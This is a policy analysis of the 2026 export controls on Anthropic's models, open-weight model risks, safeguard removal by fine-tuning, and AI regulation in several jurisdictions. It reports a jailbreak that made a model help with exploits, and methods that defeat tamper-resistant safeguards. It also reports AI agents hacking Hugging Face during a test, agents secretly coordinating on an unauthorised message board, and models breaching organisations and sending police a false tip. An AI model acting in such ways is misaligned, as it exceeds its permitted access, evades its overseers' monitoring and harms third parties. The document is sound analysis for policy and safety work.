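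Commerce could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a developer can collect huge numbers of answers from one model and use them to train another, a process called distillation. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, BIS doesn't apply the deemed-export rule to finished software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument: an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could itself be controlled technology. This would justify restricting such answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block them, which the two sides disputed. The courts may never resolve the legal question, because Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, leaving no order for them to cancel.

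### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's letter cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Rozenshtein summarises a fuller account of the government's position from Sacks. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and imposed controls only when it refused. Anthropic's statement on the night of the shutdown mentions no such request.

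Kessler said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. His answer is awkward for the government because, according to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly even of the original safeguards.

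Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in restoring the model, said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models reproduced the exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If those tests are right, Chinese intelligence could already get that exploit from a Chinese model.

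More than 80 cybersecurity executives agreed with Anthropic and signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

The evidence supports Anthropic on what the Amazon researchers obtained, but it is less informative about what a skilled attacker might have obtained with the same method. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards was far better at hacking than the models in the comparison, so officials could reasonably worry that a small gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. To justify a worldwide ban on that basis, they needed tests showing that the method worked on harder targets. Kessler told the committee only that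 the government makes its own assessments.

Anthropic also argued that the government's standard would halt all new releases if it applied to every company, since no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. The reasoning is sound, but Commerce never announced such a standard. It could have set a stricter test for models with exceptional hacking skills and left the rest alone. Because it announced no test at all, other developers couldn't tell whether they would be ordered to withdraw their models too.

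Some people suspected a political motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop Britain from using American models.

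The administration soon sought limits on OpenAI too, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the only reason. But it made a request to OpenAI instead of issuing an order like the one Anthropic received.

### Government influence over later releases

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI said the model didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. The company accepted the limit as a temporary step but objected to making such government control permanent. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote a bipartisan bill on AI, complained that political appointees were choosing each company's customers without any law or oversight.

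To get the controls lifted, Anthropic also had to agree to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. It has publicly promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. But Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms remain secret, and that Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or it decides that Anthropic has broken its promises. The letter lifting the controls guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

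In July the White House appeared to want a larger role. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, cites two people who said officials were now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a programme to work with private companies to find and fix software flaws. One source said the programme would also approve access to new models.

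A White House official denied that the government approves releases, and said decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement, when he lifted the controls, that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as reported in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler also told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

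The denial may be legally accurate, since the executive order creates no power to approve a release. But a developer that has seen Anthropic lose its two best models for 18 days has good reason to accept the government's list of customers. The evidence that officials would choose every recipient is weaker, because it comes from anonymous sources.

By late November 2026, the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert listed the June controls as revoked and showed no later attempt to restore them. The companies' own access programmes continued. OpenAI was still admitting customers to Daybreak Red that month, though this doesn't show how much influence officials had over the customer list. Commerce's right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic has no end date.

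### The cost of a blunt order

Within hours, the letter had taken offline a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. There is a good case for an emergency power, because if attackers had been using Fable 5 to shut down hospitals, weeks of consultation would have been too slow.

An emergency power can have safeguards without being slow. The government could act first, then give the developer its evidence in writing within a day or two. The order could expire after a week unless independent testers confirmed the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed something similar days before the letter arrived. His proposal would let the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism. Under the process Commerce used, the first customers waited 14 days and regained access through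 private negotiation.

BIS moved more slowly on rented chips in November, when it published its limit and gave data centres time to comply. A possible cyberattack is more urgent than a rental contract, but the urgency doesn't explain why Anthropic received no written evidence.

The order was also much broader than the danger, because officials were worried about hacking but cut off the whole model. Anthropic might instead have blocked almost all cybersecurity questions while the two sides examined the report, just as it had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. This would have disrupted a lot of ordinary programming, because the jailbreak looked like a request to repair code, but people using the model for translation or legal research would have noticed little.

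For two weeks, the order also stopped cybersecurity teams from using Mythos 5 to find flaws in important software, and some foreign partners waited longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The order did stop outsiders from using a jailbreak, but the jailbreak's known results were available from weaker models. Unless the government had much stronger evidence than it has described, the order probably did more harm than good to security.

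Commerce could do all this only because Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. A letter from Lutnick couldn't have shut down Kimi K3, the Chinese model that Moonshot AI unveiled in mid-July. CNBC said it had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the June order, called Kimi K3 "concerning" and warned that other countries wouldn't follow American rules.

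## Models anyone can download

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights soon afterwards. The company can still retrain the version on its own servers, screen its users or shut it down, but it has no control over the copies on other people's computers.

### Why publication can't be undone

The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how many copies exist or who has them, so withdrawing the original achieves little. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator found after its release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its publisher eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely.

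Users of a downloaded model also escape the classifiers on the developer's servers. *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy* (Liu, 2026) notes that DeepSeek does not supply such outer safeguards with its weights. The model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo that training by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 AISI finding that this takes minutes and a few dozen examples. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model for ordinary work, according to CFG's *Beyond the binary*.

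Gomes objects that hosted models have the same weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. But a provider can inspect the examples customers upload, close an account or end the service. It also keeps records, which nobody does for a model on a private computer, and can search them for signs of an attack, as Anthropic did when it banned accounts over possible biological weapons work.

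Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October, is in the class of models with about 3 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take up about 1.5 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 19 of them. Few people own that many, but a criminal group could rent them. Smaller open-weight models run on home computers.

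Attackers use open-weight models. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's November 2026 report on Chinese developers. This doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model. Some of the hackers may also have used DeepSeek's hosted service instead of downloading the model.

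### How much time withholding buys

If a company withholds a dangerous hosted model, it delays public access to those capabilities roughly until someone releases an equally capable model for download. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. In 2024 it estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

AISI measured the gap in hacking ability separately. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on attacks against simulated networks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

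The lag can be converted into a difference in capability. If capability doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind has

1 ÷ 2^(L/d)

of the frontier's capability. With AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months for d, a lag of four months leaves open-weight models with about 55% of the frontier's hacking capability, and a lag of seven months with about 36%.

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. That gap fits the estimate if Lambert is right that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at hacking.

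But the lag measures the difference in what models can do without safeguards. In their tests of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models, which the public cannot do. A criminal with an ordinary account has to choose between a strong model that often refuses and a weaker one that he can alter freely. An open-weight model may therefore become the best tool available to him months before it matches the frontier.

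The average also hides large differences between tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the most recent frontier models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing exploits, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, Kimi K3 never made the engine run code of its choice, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks. Open-weight models may be only months behind on attacks against neglected networks but further behind on attacks against a modern browser.

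These tests may slightly understate what Kimi K3 can do. The agencies could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, and AISI has acknowledged it makes no special effort to get the best performance out of open-weight models. An attacker with one target and plenty of time might make that effort.

Withholding a model completely could also lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, that is, training its own models on their answers. The Decoder notes that the test results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 are consistent with the accusation but don't prove it. If open-weight developers depend on distillation, withholding a model would deprive them of training material, and they would take longer to catch up than the measured lag suggests. Nobody has measured how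 much of the progress in open-weight models comes from distillation.

### Chinese developers become more cautious

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Webster (2026) observed in August that people had been predicting since January 2025 that China would turn to closed models, but Chinese companies had kept releasing open ones. Xi Jinping had called for more openness and sharing a month earlier. During the autumn, however, several Chinese companies began to limit what they published.

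Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training text and from its reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures.

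The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, 19.0% of the time instead of 9.5%. Filtering meaningfully reduced its hacking ability, but it is still a very capable hacking tool, and attackers can often retry after a failure. It also scored higher than its predecessor, so Moonshot's open-weight models became better at hacking despite the filtering. No outsider has verified Moonshot's figures. The company says it aims not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open weights. Because closed models set that frontier, Moonshot could meet this aim and still publish the most dangerous open-weight model in the world.

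Ding and Anderson describe similar steps elsewhere. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3. Alibaba went furthest and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Safety may not have been its only reason, since a company can charge for a hosted model that customers can't download.

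On 3 December, DeepSeek published its conditions for withholding a model, though it has not withheld one. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The model gets a separate level in each area.

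| Level | How the model compares | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis of how close it is to DeepSeek's red lines, extra safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

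When DeepSeek intends to publish a model, it will test the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, which is how an attacker would run it. *DeepSeek Rewrites the Rules* (Cheng, 2026) adds that at L2 the company will favour safeguards that still work after publication and will consider releasing a model in stages.

L3 is less strict than it looks, because it applies only if DeepSeek catches up with the frontier in one of the four areas. A developer that stays four to seven months behind never reaches it. Under L1, if another company publishes a dangerous model, DeepSeek may publish anything weaker without the extra analysis. This is partly reasonable, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. But if every developer followed the same rule, one reckless release would lower the standard for all of them.

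The red lines are also vague. Actualno's *China Too Becomes Worried About Safety* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. DeepSeek has promised to publish test results with every general-purpose model, which would give outsiders more evidence than before. Actualno cites a SemiAnalysis count in which only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety results.

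None of these companies has given up open weights. DeepSeek restated its commitment to them in the new policy, and TechNode reported the next day that Alibaba had released the weights of a smaller Qwen model.

### China's draft export ban

The Chinese government had signalled its own concern on October 16th. In Announcement 48 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, according to *Revision of the Technology Export Catalogue* by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

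The proposed ban covers AI technology that generates malicious code and keeps altering it. It also covers models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, the most sensitive category of national security information. Using AI to find software flaws would be allowed with a licence, probably because defenders need to do it too.

The draft would also require a licence to export the core technology of the largest models, including their weights. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal interprets this as covering any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or meets a test of world-leading performance. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the draft more narrowly, as covering only models that were also trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data. The law firm's reading, which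 treats the data test and the capability tests as separate, is more likely, because a commentary in Chinese state media also says that the data rules apply to models of any size.

The draft would leave most open releases alone, despite its reputation as an AI ban. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue*, report that companies publishing restricted AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licences. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, which makes sense because no licence can recall it. Foreigners could also keep using hosted Chinese models, since the ministry doesn't regard answering requests as exporting the model.

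Moonshot would need a licence to publish a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro but would probably get one. More importantly, the draft would give officials a chance to refuse. It leaves unclear how they would treat a general model that can write malicious code among many other things. If they counted such a model as banned technology, the automatic licence wouldn't help.

The ban is not yet law. The public could comment until 15 November, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the proposal as a draft two days later. But one requirement took effect immediately, and until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register any export of the listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says no earlier revision of the catalogue came with such a requirement, and suggests that Beijing wants better information before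 deciding what to license. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?*, the state-media commentary, says DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax registered within days and then completed open releases and overseas licensing.

The ministry says it wants to keep attackers from using AI against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing also sees hacking capability as a strategic asset. Both motives are plausible, but they could lead to different decisions. A government worried about safety would restrict a dangerous model everywhere, while one protecting an asset might keep it only from foreigners.

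### The deleted American control

While China was considering a control on model weights, the United States removed the one in its AI Diffusion Rule, known as 4E091. The removal was part of the November rule on rented computing power, according to Holland & Knight. 4E091 would have required a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same number that appears in the Chinese draft.

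The deletion changed little in practice, because the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce the control. The control also never applied to published weights, so an American company would have needed a licence to send its model to a foreign customer but not to post it online for anyone to download. The Chinese draft treats publication as an export, even if the licence is automatic.

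The US government's voluntary testing programme has a similar gap. It reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. American officials therefore pay most attention to models that a company can still withdraw.

### Removing knowledge before release

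Nobody can add a safeguard to copies already in circulation, so the protection has to be in the weights. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, as Moonshot did. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025), which concerned biology, is the most careful public experiment on this method.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on the same kind of data with documents about dangerous biology removed. To find those documents, they searched for suspicious terms and used a classifier to examine the matches more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and their other abilities were not noticeably worse.

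The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal, whereas an attacker using a filtered model also has to supply the knowledge.

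How expensive was that attack? A common estimate for the operations needed to train a model is

6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

which here gives 6 × 6.9 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^8, or about 1.2 × 10^19. An H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in under nine hours. The experiment shows that filtering can defeat an attacker with modest resources. It doesn't show that filtering would stop a government, which could collect far more text and train for weeks. Larger models cost more to retrain, but they may also learn faster from the same text.

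Another weakness of filtering is that the models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. An attacker with the right scientific papers could give them to the model and ask for help, which would be cheaper than retraining it. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't know what to look for.

Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A model can be good at medicine without being trained on detailed papers about making a virus more dangerous. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming, because finding a flaw mostly requires a good understanding of code. This probably explains why Moonshot's filtering, which left the model's general coding ability in place, lowered its score by less than ten points. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering offers a good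 balance of cost and effectiveness but that no current method eliminates the risk.

Another approach is to concentrate dangerous knowledge in one part of a model and then delete that part. Shilov and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did when a standard method had been used to remove it from a finished model. A developer could in principle keep the complete version for vetted users and publish the one without the removed knowledge. But the result is preliminary, because the model had only about 254 million weights, fewer than a ten-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

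Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights until the attacks stopped working. They reported that the safeguards survived thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat the method. In some cases, presenting the same examples in a different random order was enough.

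Before publishing a model, a developer can test its safeguards only against the attacks it can think of, while attackers have years to find others and can share whatever works. The developer can repair a hosted model the day it discovers a weakness, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. For now, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the only protection with good evidence that it makes a published model meaningfully harder to misuse, and that evidence is better for biology than for hacking.

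### Full openness or release in tiers

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need them. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents after closed models refused to help. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Someone the article identifies as Papadatos replied that this is overstated, because ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can adapt.

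Both are right about different defenders. Hugging Face had skilled engineers who could put a new model to work during an attack, but most hospitals have no such engineers. The incident also shows that vetted access was too slow or too narrow, a problem that providers could fix without publishing any weights. Until they do, withholding open-weight models from defenders does real harm.

Researchers also benefit, because they can study a downloaded model's inner workings, repeat one another's experiments and look for faults the developer missed. A hosted model may change or disappear before anyone has checked a published result. However, much of this work doesn't require the most capable model. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, used models hundreds of times smaller than the largest open ones.

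The argument that open models give users independence is harder to answer. Gomes cites a study that found only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the chips AI needs. Most governments will never train a leading model, so they can either download one or depend on a foreign company. In June 2026, a letter from Washington cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 in the world. Nobody could have done that to a hospital running its own copy of GLM-5.2. A release can't be undone, which makes it dangerous but also protects users from losing the model. Some people also value open weights as a check on the power of a few companies.

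Gomes warns that restrictions without an alternative would push users towards unmonitored services and smuggled hardware. But he concedes that the weights that give a country independence also let an attacker remove the safeguards. A public hospital or a tax office can do most of its work with a model well behind the frontier. The case for independence is therefore strong for most open-weight models and weaker for the few that would give attackers new capabilities.

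CFG proposes a tiered system on this basis, in which developers would publish a model only when they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Less capable models would face few conditions. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. This would let a national laboratory run a powerful model on its own computers, but the weights could leak from any recipient, and a single leak would have the same effect as publishing them.

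The best objection to tiers is that they restrain only the developers who adopt them. CFG itself objects that one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. If 20 developers can build such a model, even a small chance that each will publish it adds up to a large chance that at least one will. DeepSeek's conditions and Moonshot's filtering do little good if a competitor publishes an equally capable model without either.

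A delay can still be worthwhile even if someone else eventually publishes. A developer could host a new model for several months while vetted defenders use it to find and fix flaws, then publish the weights. Users who want independence would have to wait those months, but if the weights were published first and the tests had missed something, the developer could never correct the mistake.

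## Who has legal power to stop a developer

DeepSeek's release conditions and Moonshot's filtering are voluntary. They do not apply to other developers, and either company could drop its own at any time. A government would need legal power to stop a reckless developer, and might need to use it long before a release, because a model can do harm during testing or internal deployment (the developer's own use of an unreleased model). The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test, not acting for a customer.

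The table compares what authorities can do in seven jurisdictions. The maximum fines come from the laws themselves.

| Law and starting date | Halt a training run? | Block internal use? | Block a release? | Inspect? | Maximum fine | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | No express power | No express power | Yes, can restrict, withdraw or recall | Yes, documents and the model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
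| US federal law, no statute on frontier models | No express power | Partly, export controls can cover foreign staff | Partly, through export controls or a court order | FTC can demand documents and testimony | None specific to AI; for export violations, about $300,000 before inflation or twice the transaction's value | Export controls on Anthropic, June; FTC demands, October |
| California SB 53, 1 January 2026 | No | No | No | No, but receives reports | $1 million per violation | None |
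| New York RAISE Act, 1 January 2027 | Only for lack of a filing | Only for lack of a filing | Only for lack of a filing | No, but receives reports | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day without a filing | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315, 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Only for lack of a filing | Only for lack of a filing | Only for lack of a filing | Through a private auditor | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day without a filing | Not yet in force |
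| United Kingdom, no frontier AI law | No | No | No | Only if the developer agrees | None | Voluntary testing |
| China's generative AI rules, 15 August 2023 | No | No | Yes, for public services | Yes | Set by other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law (10 million yuan) | Orders against small unregistered services |

### The EU, Britain and China

The EU has the clearest powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand a developer's documents and, if those are not enough, examine the model itself, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, and the developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic had no comparable way to challenge the US Commerce Department's decision to cut off Claude Fable 5.

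These powers mostly begin when a model reaches the market. The AI Act exempts research and development before that point and generally does not cover models that a company uses only internally. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 training operations. Officials may therefore learn about a powerful model early, but they have no express power to stop the training run. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the enforcement team has only 36 people.

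Britain is in the opposite position, with skilled testers but no legal powers. AISI ran some of the hardest public hacking tests of 2026, but it depends on developers for access and can't order them to act on the results. A government update on 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

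China requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can ask how the company trained its model and can suspend the service. The rules exempt research and internal use, and the assessments deal much more with political content than with hacking. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 would also require a licence to publish the largest models' weights. Chinese officials can also pressure a company without citing a law, so the table probably understates their influence.

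### Disclosure laws in the American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to a "large frontier developer", which has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" a model's release. The state may therefore have no chance to review the summary before launch.

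The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. No official can halt the model because of what a summary contains. Only the Attorney General can sue, and only for money.

A developer with less than $500 million in revenue that trains an equally powerful model must still report serious incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

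California legislators had considered tougher rules. Amendments lowered SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, also prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this prohibition with disclosure duties similar to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will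 administer the law, according to Davis Polk.

Illinois went further on inspection. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state to require an annual independent audit of large developers. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before final passage gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

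Illinois and New York will also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. On the Illinois form, the company has to give little more than its names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing authority, the state agency gets no power to reject a filing on the grounds that the model is dangerous. A company that never filed would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

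California's SB 813, which passed the legislature in 2026, would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane (2026) explains OpenAI's support for the bill in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Competent assessors would help, but somebody with authority would still have to act on their findings.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard because developers operate their models in all of them. If so, it is a standard for disclosure. Florida's attorney general made the most forceful state proposal, asking in September for criminal sanctions and the power to suspend an AI company from operating in the state.

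Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which ran to 269 pages according to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (Zvi, 2026). For now, federal officials have to adapt older laws, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can ask a court to stop an unfair or deceptive practice, but it usually can't fine a company for a first offence.

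### What the maximum fine costs

OpenAI's chief financial officer put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, California's maximum fine for one violation would be

$1,000,000 ÷ $20,000,000,000 = 0.005%

of a year's revenue, which the company takes in about 26 minutes. Even a company with only $500 million in revenue would lose just 0.2%. The EU's maximum, by contrast, would be 3% × $20 billion, or $600 million. Annualised revenue is higher than what a growing company actually earned over the year, so the true EU maximum would be somewhat lower.

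A state could find several violations in one case, and a lawsuit could expose embarrassing documents. But a developer that weighed only the fine against the cost of postponing a major release would almost always pay the fine. The EU's maximum fine could change that decision, if the Commission were willing to impose a fine close to it.

### Who reported the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's detailed report appeared on 26 August, along with outside reviews by METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

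SB 53 was in force by then, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to tell California anything. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds involve death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. California could argue that the secret message board fits that description. OpenAI could reply that the agents were taking a hacking test, though it had not designed the test to make them deceive anyone.

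Legislators chose the narrow definition deliberately. The California Assembly analysis records that they had limited some categories to incidents that actually caused harm. This spares companies from reporting every malfunction, but it also excludes near misses that reveal the same weakness as a disaster would. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53. As Lehane describes the proposal, a developer would have to promptly notify any organisation whose security its models breached during development or testing, if the models accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential data.

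Anthropic's incidents took longer to reach the public. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. A malicious software package made by Claude Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic announced a fourth hacking incident in September.

Another case became public in October. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip.

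Voluntary disclosure eventually worked in these cases, and both companies published facts that hurt them. But the delays left affected organisations with less time to protect themselves. Under Illinois's coming 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack by 23 July if it counted as a critical safety incident. It might not have, because Illinois copied California's narrow definition.

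### The legal consequences so far

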